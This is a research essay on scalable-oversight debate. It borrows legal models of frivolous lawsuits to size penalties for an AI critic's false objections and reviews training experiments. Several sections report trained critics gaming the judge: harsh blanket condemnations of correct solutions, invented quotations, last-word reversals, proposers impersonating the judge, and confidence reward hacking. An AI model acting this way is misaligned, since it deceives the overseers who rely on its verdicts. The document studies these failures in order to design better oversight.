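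Now suppose the suit costs each side 80 and the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning 100. The suit's expected value to the plaintiff is 60 − 80 = −20 under the American rule and 60 − 0.4 × 160 = −4 under loser-pays, so the plaintiff doesn't sue under either rule, even though they would probably win.

If the court errs equally often in each direction, a case that only just deserves to win has a 50% chance of winning, so plaintiffs should sue when their chance is above 50%. In the cheap case, suing is profitable when the chance of winning is above 5% under the American rule and about 9% under loser-pays. In the expensive case, the thresholds are 80% and about 62%. Loser-pays comes closer to 50% in both cases, but it matches 50% exactly only if the two sides' legal costs happen to add up to the award.

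### Looking at how badly someone lost

Bebchuk and Chang propose shifting costs according to the margin of victory, meaning how far the court's estimate of the case lies from the threshold. A plaintiff who loses by a wide margin is less likely to have believed in the case than one who loses narrowly, and a plaintiff who wins easily probably had good reason to sue. A court can therefore penalize hopeless suits without penalizing every loser.

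Suppose the court's error is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum in either direction. In the expensive case, the formula then requires the defendant to repay the plaintiff's costs whenever the plaintiff wins by more than a quarter of that maximum. A plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning has a 47.5% chance of getting the 80 back. That is worth 38 on average, which turns an average loss of 20 into an average gain of 18. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning would still lose 18 on average, and so doesn't sue.

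| Rule | Costs of 5 a side, 10% chance | Costs of 80 a side, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| American rule | +5 | −20 |
| Loser-pays | +1 | −4 |
| Best rule based on the margin | 0 | +18 |

The remedy is much less effective in the low-cost example. The most the court can do is make plaintiffs with weak cases pay both sides' costs every time, even if they win. A plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning then only breaks even, but one with a 30% chance still expects to gain 20, because the average award of 30 exceeds the 10 in costs. Bebchuk and Chang conclude that courts would need penalties larger than legal costs to deter such suits.

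They interpret Rule 11, which lets American federal judges sanction lawyers for baseless filings, as a margin rule of this kind. They also admit that courts would rarely know enough about their own errors to set the margins precisely, and that both sides might spend more arguing about the margin. Ordinary loser-pays may also increase spending. Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar (1984), in *An Economic Analysis of Alternative Fee Shifting Systems*, let each side choose how much to spend on lawyers, and conclude that a switch to loser-pays would raise the total because more depends on the verdict and each side hopes the other will pay the bill.

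### Separating the award from the penalty

A loser-pays rule both gives winners more, because they recover their costs, and penalizes losers. In *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993) treat the award to winners and the penalty for losers as separate amounts that a court could choose freely.

In their example, two people are equally likely to suffer an injury. One would have a 30% chance of winning in court and the other an 80% chance, perhaps because only one of them kept a receipt. A trial costs each side $20,000. With an award of $100,000 and no penalty, both would sue, and the person who caused the injury would pay an average of $75,000, including legal costs.

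Now the court raises the award to $174,000 and charges losing plaintiffs $46,000. The plaintiff with the 30% chance expects to win $52,200 and pay $32,200 in penalties. That leaves $20,000, exactly the cost of a trial, so suing no longer brings a gain. The plaintiff with the 80% chance gains more than before. The injurer still expects to pay $75,000, so the incentive to be careful is unchanged, but half as many cases go to trial. A loser-pays rule would in effect raise the award by only $20,000 and set the penalty at $20,000, so the plaintiff with the 30% chance would still sue.

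A penalty therefore need not reduce the total pressure on the defendant, provided that successful plaintiffs receive more. This suggests that a debate designer who penalizes failed objections should also consider raising the reward for successful ones. In the example, however, both plaintiffs were injured, and the one who gives up has a true complaint that is hard to prove. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's injurer cannot choose whom to injure, so the higher award to the other plaintiff makes up for the lost suit. A proposer in training might well learn to make errors that critics have trouble proving, in which case the higher reward would not make up for the lost objections.

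By the same logic, both amounts should be as large as possible, though Polinsky and Rubinfeld set aside limits on what people can pay. Their separate article *Sanctioning Frivolous Suits* (1993) is about suits that should never have been brought. Like the work on awards, it focuses on how large the payments should be, while Bebchuk and Chang focus on when a court should impose them, and a debate designer has to decide both.

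### Does anything in debate resemble a settlement?

A settlement can leave both sides better off because it saves the cost of fighting the case. In the nuisance example, the plaintiff and defendant share the $200 that a defence would have cost. The proposer and critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments have no such savings to share, because arguing carries no penalty apart from the deduction for long critiques. Their rewards always add up to 1, so no deal can leave both better off.

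The nearest equivalent to a settlement is a proposer conceding an objection. Barnes and Christiano's rules allow debaters to do this, but it saves no money. Even a proposer that cannot reply might learn over many rounds to avoid correct steps that critics find easy to attack, or to write vaguer answers. This loss would resemble a nuisance payment, except that no one would have agreed to it.

Nuisance value could return if a designer penalized every reply. Suppose a proposer loses 0.1 for writing a reply but only 0.08 for leaving a false objection unanswered. The proposer will let the objection stand even if it could easily refute it. A penalty for false objections does not create this problem.

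People who supervise a debate also have reason to save time. Someone who changes a correct line of a contract because checking the complaint would take an hour is in much the same position as the defendant who pays $180. The advice about spreading costs is useful here too. If critics keep raising the same false objection, it may be worth preparing one thorough answer that judges can reuse.

Some legal reformers have proposed removing settlements from lawsuits too. Rosenberg and Shavell later suggested letting defendants make settlements unenforceable, so that nobody could profit from a nuisance suit. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replies that this would also block legitimate suits. For example, the plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 would not file without the prospect of a settlement, because a trial costs too much. Debate avoids this harm because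 a critic doesn't have to pay to take a sound objection to the judge.

### An objector that learns from rewards

The harm that bluffers do to genuine plaintiffs doesn't depend on money, so it can arise in AI debate as well. A judge that hears many false objections and can't tell them from sound ones has good reason to discount them all. The puzzle about filing costs could also apply. If a penalty makes critics more honest and the judge responds by checking less, bluffing becomes worthwhile again. This is a realistic concern, because Elasky and colleagues found judges that checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. A developer could avoid the problem by making the judge check just as carefully even as critics become more reliable.

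Bebchuk and Chang's model fits debate best because it involves no settlement, only a chance that the judge will err. Under the American rule, a critic loses almost nothing by objecting, so it should object whenever it has any chance of persuading the judge. A loser-pays rule would make no difference because there are no legal fees to shift, so the designer has to invent a penalty, which can be any size.

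The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues collect from the judge provide a rough counterpart to the margin of victory. An objection that wins no votes looks worse than one that wins three, so a designer could penalize only the first. But all eight votes come from the same judge, which may make the same mistake each time. A critic that cannot locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument might lose every vote even if it is right that the argument fails. The margin is useful only if the judge's errors are somewhat random, which is not guaranteed.

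Bebchuk and Chang also allow for suits that society wants people to bring even though they will probably lose, such as those that test a new legal theory. A designer who agrees with Elasky and colleagues that accepting a wrong answer is the worse error should likewise want some objections that will probably fail, and should therefore set a smaller penalty.

An AI critic also responds to a penalty differently from a human plaintiff, because it has no savings to lose and no fear of ruin. Bebchuk and Chang note that a given penalty deters cautious people more than people who care only about the average outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at average reward, so a penalty that deters human plaintiffs from bringing good claims might have a milder effect on a trained critic.

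But training could also silence a critic in a way that has no parallel in court. A critic that is still bad at finding errors will be penalized often, so it may learn to stop objecting before it has learned to object well. Once it never objects, it gets no further practice. This is a reason to be wary of large penalties early in training, even if the critic would later be skilled enough to object despite them.

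Finally, most of these models assume that plaintiffs know their chances. Bone instead studies plaintiffs who haven't investigated their claims. The defendant knows whether the claim has merit, and the plaintiff could find out at moderate cost. Some plaintiffs sue without checking, even though they know that a frivolous suit would always lose and never bring a settlement. A critic can likewise object to a step that it hasn't worked through. Ideally, a penalty would lead the critic to check first rather than keep quiet, but that can happen only if it is able to check and checking is less of a burden than the penalty.

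## Calculating a penalty when the judge makes mistakes

Plaintiffs in Bebchuk and Chang's model sue whenever their chance of winning justifies the cost. A designer who knows roughly how often the judge errs can use the same reasoning to work out how large a fine an AI critic should face. The derivation below is original, but it uses standard decision theory, and parts of it match formulas from law, medicine and exam marking.

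### When it pays to object

Suppose a critic can object or stay silent, and silence earns 0. An objection that the judge upholds earns *G*, and one that the judge rejects costs a fine *F*. The critic may also pay a fee *k* for objecting at all, whatever the outcome. If the judge upholds the objection with probability *q*, objecting earns on average

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*F* − *k*,

which is more than 0 when

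*q* > (*F* + *k*)/(*G* + *F*).

Polinsky and Rubinfeld derive the same threshold for a plaintiff, with the award in place of *G*, the penalty for losing in place of *F* and the plaintiff's trial costs in place of *k*.

The chance of success depends on the judge as well as on the objection. Let *s* be the share of sound objections that the judge upholds, and *f* the share of unfounded ones that it upholds by mistake. A critic that thinks its objection is sound with probability *p* then succeeds with probability

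*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*).

With a perfect judge, *q* equals *p*. If the judge upholds 80% of sound objections and 30% of unfounded ones, an objection the critic made up still has a 30% chance of being upheld, and one the critic knows to be sound has only an 80% chance.

A fine should at least stop the inventions (*p* = 0) without silencing the objections that the critic knows to be sound (*p* = 1). Putting *q* = *f* and then *q* = *s* into the threshold gives the range of fines that does both:

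(*fG* − *k*)/(1 − *f*) < *F* < (*sG* − *k*)/(1 − *s*).

If a successful objection earns 1 and there is no fee, the fine must be between 0.43 and 4 for this judge. If the judge upholds 60% of unfounded objections, the fine must be between 1.5 and 4. This doubling of *f* more than triples the smallest useful fine, because a judge that is easier to fool awards the prize more often and imposes the fine less often. A suitable fine exists as long as the judge upholds sound objections more often than unfounded ones and the fee is smaller than *sG*, the average amount a sound objection wins. If the judge can't tell the two apart, no fine can deter unfounded objections without also deterring sound ones.

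The calculation works only if a critic that concedes receives a fixed reward. Kenton and colleagues' critic receives 1 − *r* whatever it writes, so it can still gain by conceding if the judge rejects the answer. A designer who wants to use these formulas would have to set a separate, fixed reward for conceding.

### Choosing a fine within the range

Critics are rarely certain, so the designer also has to decide how doubtful an objection is still worth hearing. Let *B* be the benefit of a sound objection and *C* the cost of a false alarm. The overseer gains on average from an objection when *pB* is more than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

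*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a sound objection adds 4 points and a false alarm subtracts 1, the critic should object whenever it is at least 20% sure that its objection is sound.

Doctors have a similar rule for treating a patient who may or may not have a disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam et al., 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm, which is worth giving when the chance of disease is above 10%. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a version for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, in which the expected saving from a comment should exceed the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Someone has to check the comment whether or not it is right, so the checking cost works like the fee *k*. With a perfect judge, a designer could copy the overseer's saving,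 checking cost and false-alarm cost into the critic's reward.

The fine has to be larger when the judge is imperfect. For a 20% threshold, the designer calculates *q* at *p* = 0.2 and sets the fine to *F* = (*qG* − *k*)/(1 − *q*).

| Judge | Fines that stop inventions and spare known flaws | Chance of success when the critic is 20% sure | Fine that makes 20% the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Anything above 0 | 20% | 0.25 |
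| Upholds 80% of sound and 30% of unfounded objections | 0.43 to 4 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Upholds 80% of sound and 60% of unfounded objections | 1.5 to 4 | 64% | 1.78 |

The fine of 0.25 would be useless with either of the imperfect judges. It deters only objections with less than a 20% chance of success, and with these judges even an invented objection has a better chance than that.

A designer could estimate *s* and *f* by showing the judge objections to answers already known to be right or wrong. But *f* will rise if the critic becomes more persuasive in training. If the designer measures *f* as 30% and sets the fine at 0.67, and the critic then learns to fool the judge 60% of the time, the critic will object to every answer. The fine can also be too high. If it is 1.78 when *f* is really 30%, the critic will withhold every objection it is less than 68% sure of.

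Whether it is worse to set the penalty too high or too low depends on how many of the possible objections are sound. If the critic's confidence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the right penalty gives the overseer an average gain of 1.6 per opportunity to object. A penalty so low that the critic objects to everything gives 1.5, and the excessive penalty gives only 1.02, so setting it too low is much safer in this case. But if fewer than one in five possible objections are sound, a critic that objects to everything is worse than no critic. This could easily happen late in training, when most answers are right.

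The table also holds *C* fixed, although a false alarm probably does more damage when the judge is easier to fool. If *C* doubles to 2 as *f* rises from 30% to 60%, the right fine is 2 instead of 1.78.

### Training models with a fine

With a perfect judge, a prize of 1 and no fee, the fine for a threshold *t* is *t*/(1 − *t*). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this penalty for wrong answers in tests of language models, with 0 points for "I don't know". A model should then answer only if its confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit its formula. Some human exams, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT, also deduct marks for wrong answers.

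A model that can answer or abstain faces much the same choice as a critic that can object or stay silent, and an answer key serves as an almost perfect judge. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles in *Honesty over Accuracy*, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time and abstained much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

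The formula doesn't predict that last result. A fine of 20 requires about 95% confidence, and if the judge is perfect, no fine should silence a model that knows it is right. Heavy fines for early mistakes probably drove the model to stop answering. The copy with a fine of 10 nearly stopped too, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but that rate fell to about 10% by step 300. A large fine can therefore cause chilling even if it falls within the calculated range.

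In a second experiment, on competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems.

Telling a model about the penalty is no substitute for training the model with it. Mohamadi and colleagues also told 11 then-leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and most still abstained less than 1% of the time.

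Some training methods also remove the effect of the fine's size. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to GRPO, a common method that compares several outputs for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a critic produces eight outputs, of which six contain no objection and two contain objections that fail. Each failed objection then scores −1.73 and each output without an objection scores 0.58, whether the fine was 0.1 or 10. The size of the fine affects the scores only in groups that contain successful objections, failed objections and outputs without an objection, and such groups were rare in their training runs.

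He and colleagues removed the division. Very large fines could then dominate the training and make it unstable, so the team gradually scaled down the prize and the fine together, which leaves the threshold unchanged. For a 90% threshold, for example, a prize of 1 and a fine of 9 become a prize of 0.1 and a fine of 0.9. A single model learned to follow whatever threshold the user stated. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That is well short of the 90% the user asked for, so the model was overconfident even with a reliable answer key.

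### Fees, fines and payments to the proposer

A designer could charge a flat fee for every objection instead of fining failed ones. The critic then objects when *q* is above *k*/*G*. If the judge upholds 30% of unfounded objections, a fee of 0.40 produces the same 20% threshold as a fine of 0.67.

The fee also applies to objections that succeed. A critic that knows its objection is sound earns 0.40 on average with the fee and 0.67 with the fine. This difference matters when finding a flaw takes effort, such as working through a long proof, because the critic needs enough reward to make the search worthwhile. If the judge upholds 60% of unfounded objections, the fee has to be 0.64, and a sound objection then earns only 0.16.

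A fee and a fine that set the same threshold differ only in scale. For example, the smaller rewards that He and colleagues used for the 90% threshold equal those from a prize of 1 and a flat fee of 0.9. They found that using the smaller rewards from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, so they phased them in. A flat fee might therefore teach a critic more slowly than the equivalent fine.

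The fine could also go to the proposer, as the penalty in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model goes to the defendant. The critic faces the same choice because it loses the same amount either way, but the proposer has a stronger reason to refute false objections. The two players' rewards can still add up to a constant, as many debate protocols require.

If the proposer gains whatever the critic loses, it gains from baseless objections too. With a fine of 0.67 and a judge that upholds 30% of baseless objections, the critic loses an average of 0.17 on each one, and the proposer collects it. The proposer could then gain by writing correct steps that look wrong. It would also collect the fine whenever the judge mistakenly rejected a sound objection, so it would sometimes earn a bonus for a wrong answer. A fine that nobody collects avoids both problems and seems the better default, unless the proposer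 needs the extra incentive to reply.

### Scoring the critic's confidence

With fees and fines, the judge sees only an objection, which might come from a critic that is 25% sure or 95% sure. The critic could instead state its confidence and receive a reward that depends on it. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward based on one such rule, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Applied to a critic that states a confidence *c*, their formula gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the judge upholds the objection and −*c*² if the judge rejects it. Suppose the objection really has a 40% chance:

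| Stated confidence | Reward if the judge upholds it | Reward if the judge rejects it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |

The critic does best by stating 40%. If it exaggerates and fails, it loses far more than if it had admitted its doubts.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rules like this are equivalent to imposing many fixed fines at once. A critic that states 40% in effect accepts every bet whose threshold is below 40% and declines the rest. The Brier version gives more weight to bets with low thresholds.

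Small changes to the formula can ruin it. If the reward is the Brier score alone, with no bonus for being right, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and observed it in training on real datasets. A critic that can stay silent would do best to say nothing unless it was certain, because the Brier score alone is never above 0. If the logarithmic score, another well-known proper rule, replaced the Brier score and the bonus for success were 1, a critic would stay silent unless it had at least a 65% chance of winning.

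Even Damani and colleagues' formula doesn't discourage baseless objections by itself. A critic that truthfully states the chance *q* that the judge will uphold its objection gets an average reward of *q*², which is never negative. If the judge upholds 30% of invented objections, each one earns 0.09 on average. Subtracting a fixed 0.16 per objection solves this, because the average reward is then positive only when *q* is above 40%, which again means the critic is at least 20% sure that its objection is valid.

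The table below compares the charges that set this threshold, assuming that the judge upholds 80% of sound objections and that success earns 1 before any charge or confidence score.

| Form of charge | Size if *f* = 30% | Average reward for a known flaw | Size if *f* = 60% | Average reward for a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Fine on failure, whoever receives it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
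| Scored confidence plus a flat fee | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The critic receives a smaller reward when its stated confidence is scored than when it faces a fine, but the overseer learns more. The critic reports its chance of convincing the judge, which differs from the chance that the objection is sound. A designer who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the second from the first. Suppose the judge upholds 80% of sound objections and a fraction *f* of unsound ones. If *f* is 30%, a stated confidence of 40% means that the critic is 20% sure its objection is sound. If *f* is 60%, all honest reports fall between 60% and 80%, and an error of four percentage points in the report becomes an error of 20 points after conversion.

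Trained models may not be accurate enough for this. Damani and colleagues' method cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3 on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. The gap was still 21 points on unfamiliar kinds of question. That might be small enough for deciding which objections to check first, but it is far too large for calculating a penalty if the judge is easy to fool.

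### Can a judge fine a critic that has fooled it?

All of these charges depend on the judge's verdict, which seems circular. A fine is needed because false objections sometimes fool the judge, but a critic that fools the judge wins the prize and avoids the fine.

The formulas partly address this, because a larger fine can make up for the false objections that escape it. Polinsky and Rubinfeld note a parallel with the economist Gary Becker's theory of law enforcement, in which higher fines allow the authorities to catch fewer offenders without weakening deterrence. If a judge upholds 60% of invented objections, a fine above 1.5 on the other 40% makes inventing them unprofitable.

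But this works only if the critic can't predict which inventions will succeed. An *f* of 30% could mean that every invention has a 30% chance, or that the judge always believes three kinds of invention in ten and never believes the rest. In the second case, a critic that learns which kinds work is never fined. Deterring a trick that works 90% of the time takes a fine above 9, but any fine above 4 also deters the critic from raising objections it knows to be sound. Fines therefore fail once the critic finds a trick that persuades the judge more reliably than sound objections do, and training on the judge's verdicts rewards the critic for finding such tricks.

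There is some evidence that judges can be this credulous. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared judges' recall, roughly the share of cases they classified correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Across three pairings of models, recall was 0.78 to 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.47 to 0.56 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judges often simply deferred to the critic. These numbers can't be used as *s* and *f*, because a critic could also be wrong by agreeing with a bad answer, and the questions that critics got wrong were probably harder. Still, they make it seem quite plausible that a judge could uphold half of all false objections.

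The usual reply to the circularity argument is that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. It earned its full reward for predicting the score that experts gave, so it could correctly give a flawed proof a low score while inventing the flaws. They added a second model to check whether the stated flaws existed, which they call meta-verification, and report that this was easier than finding flaws from scratch and took less training data to learn. Trębacz and colleagues observe that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed change usually takes a few targeted checks. But they compare the critic's work with the proposer's, so their observation supports the reply only indirectly.

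The reply is convincing for specific objections. If a critic supplies an input on which a program supposedly fails, someone can run the program. The reply is much less convincing for a complaint that a long proof has a gap somewhere. An easy check also helps only if the judge does it. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate in two pairings. In those pairings, judges without a critic checked the answer themselves in 61% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts, while judges with a critic did so in only 16% to 53%. In the other three pairings, judges with a critic checked at least 91% of the time.

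A designer can avoid relying on the judge's first impression by having a more careful checker re-examine some of the objections that the judge upholds. Suppose the checker examines one in ten and never errs, and a critic whose objection it finds unfounded loses the prize of 1 and pays a fine. A critic whose false objection the judge has upheld keeps the prize nine times in ten, so the fine must exceed 9 to make such objections unprofitable. This figure doesn't depend on *f*, so it holds even for a trick that fools the judge every time. Critics with sound objections never pay the fine, however large it is. If the checker instead wrongly rejects one in twenty of the sound objections it examines, a fine of 9 lowers the average value of a sound objection that the judge has upheld by only 5%.

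Rare, heavy fines are risky in training, as the models that stopped answering show. Checking half of the upheld objections would reduce the necessary fine from 9 to 1, so a designer who can run more checks should probably do so instead of imposing larger fines. The checker must also be able to detect the critic's best tricks, which might also fool a second copy of the same judge given the same transcript.

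## Training experiments in which false objections cost the critic nothing

A critic that loses nothing by making false objections has an incentive to object to every answer, and in training experiments critics have learned to do almost exactly that. In two experiments the proposer still kept getting better at mathematics, so debate may not need a penalty for false objections. But the same kind of reward has ruined training in other cases, so it matters what limited the harm in these two.

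### A critic that condemned every solution

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment in which Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solutions, and the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. In the longer of two versions, the proposer could answer the critique before the critic gave a final reply.

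After about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by complaining that it fell short of a complete proof. It had also learned to say in its first critique that a solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in its final statement, which the proposer could not answer. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, it classified solutions almost perfectly at first, but it too began to reject correct ones, though more slowly and less often.

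Even so, the proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising. With the Llama judge, it ended up between the accuracies of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on the correct answers.

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects many correct solutions, probably because training compared each solution with the average of eight attempts at the same problem, so the judge's overall acceptance rate made no difference. Suppose the judge would normally accept 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's bluffs lower these figures to 35% and 5%. A correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours it. The proposer would stop learning only if the bluffs closed that gap.

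The experiment is weak evidence that this happens reliably. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to reason within that limit.

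The team that ran the experiment blamed the bluffing on two features of the game. The critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, so it had no incentive to be honest, and it also spoke last. The team suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They were unsure whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

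Nobody seems to have tested either remedy in this form since. If the same small judge decided when to impose the penalty, it would fail to penalize the most persuasive false objections.

### Shorter critiques

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

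The critic still received 1 − *r*, minus a deduction that grew with every word over a limit of 50, 100 or 150. With these limits, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. It peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures.

The two-point difference is small. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but notes that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also pools four debate runs with different settings.

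Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time and its accuracy was falling. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge kept checking solutions step by step, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two points.

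The critic was not honest in these runs either. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some of its objections were good, such as those about skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others were nitpicks, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The nitpicks seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes but sometimes won one or two, which was enough to make them worth raising.

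Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct. After training, critics given either prompt nitpicked in the same way.

The word limit therefore made bluffs less effective but didn't remove the incentive to bluff. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic succeeded in their earlier runs without a limit because the judge preferred long arguments, a preference that a short critique can't exploit. The critic in the Qwen3-30B experiment could write several hundred words, which may be one reason it did more damage, although the models and problems were also different.

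A word limit is easier to enforce than a penalty for false objections, because a computer can count words and nobody has to decide who was right. Choosing the limit is difficult. At 150 words the critic had already begun to use bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy did not fall. Another judge might need a lower limit. A developer without correct answers could at least watch for a critic that wins nearly every debate, but this could also happen because the proposer is usually wrong.

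### Letting the proposer reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. The critic's bluffs then became much bolder. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in capitals. These bluffs easily swayed the judge.

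Letting the proposer reply helped considerably. The judge's verdicts deteriorated more slowly, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The replies too used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. But an invented quotation is easy to expose once someone tells the judge to look for it in the solution, and the judge went back to checking mathematical details. Preliminary runs with the normal judge found no benefit from a reply.

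In the Qwen3-30B experiment, the proposer could also reply, but the critic's bluffs still worked, and its reversals came in the final statement, after the reply. Speaking last may therefore matter more than being able to reply. This is a guess, because neither team varied only the speaking order.

Replies change few verdicts when the judge already checks carefully. In the three pairings where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, removing everything after the critic's opening statement left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. But those critics had not been trained to win, so there were fewer bluffs for a reply to expose.

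One advantage of a reply over a penalty is that it does not directly lower the reward of a critic with a sound objection. But it lets the proposer try to persuade the judge to reject that objection, and training rewards the proposer for succeeding.

### Choosing the most damaging critique

The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated what happens when critics become better at winning, without training any. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was right. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers sampled ten critiques and selected the one that lowered the judge's estimate most. To imitate a trained proposer, they selected the solution with the best score after the critique.

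The problems included programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in the language Lean. On the programming tasks, selecting the solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy without a critic but raised it with one. The critics were useful even though they were forbidden to concede and so had to attack correct solutions too. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

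Selecting the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference on average. One of the researchers later reported in a comment that averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques raised accuracy a lot, whereas selecting the most damaging of them added little, except on programming tasks where the proposer could reply. Averaging could be a simple protection against bluffs, because a single made-up objection that happened to persuade the judge would count for less, but it would not protect against a trick that fools the judge every time.

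These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues because the two methods test different things. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, and they conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Selecting from ten critiques can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally. Reinforcement learning can develop a rare trick and repeat it on every problem, and a proposer that trains for long enough against a frozen critic can learn to get past that critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that work across many problems. Such tricks are probably common, since Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to persuade a judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them.

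One of Arcadia's examples also shows how a penalty could go wrong. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a network with a centre connected to two outer points, the formula gives 6. After one critique worked through this case and concluded that 6 was right, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique said the right number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

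Arcadia Alignment present the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct average is 5 steps. The first step always reaches an outer point. Each attempt to reach the other one then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The critic had picked a case in which the formula does fail, but supported its objection with a wrong number. A strict penalty for objections whose stated ground is wrong would therefore apply to the critique that exposed the faulty program and not to the one that missed the fault.

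False claims may also carry a penalty that no designer imposed. To save money, the researchers gave the critics in this experiment no private reasoning, so the critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before settling on a real one. The researchers remark that by then the judge would be very suspicious, even if the last flaw was real, but they did not measure this. If such suspicion is common, false objections hurt a critic that also has a sound one to make, but not a critic facing a correct answer, which has no sound objection for the judge to doubt.

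### Letting the critic agree

A designer could give the critic a better alternative to objecting instead of penalizing false objections. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, and the results were no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. They don't explain why. Draws may have given the critic an easy way to avoid searching for errors, which would be a form of chilling.

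They also tested whether the model could recognise correct solutions at all. In one experiment, they used the true answers to reward it for classifying fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In another, they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. Progress was slow, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or changed too little in response to good arguments.

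The first result is encouraging for penalties, because a penalty can separate sound objections from bluffs only if the critic can tell them apart. But if honest argument moves the judge as little as in the second result, a penalty based on that judge's verdicts will often punish critics that were right.

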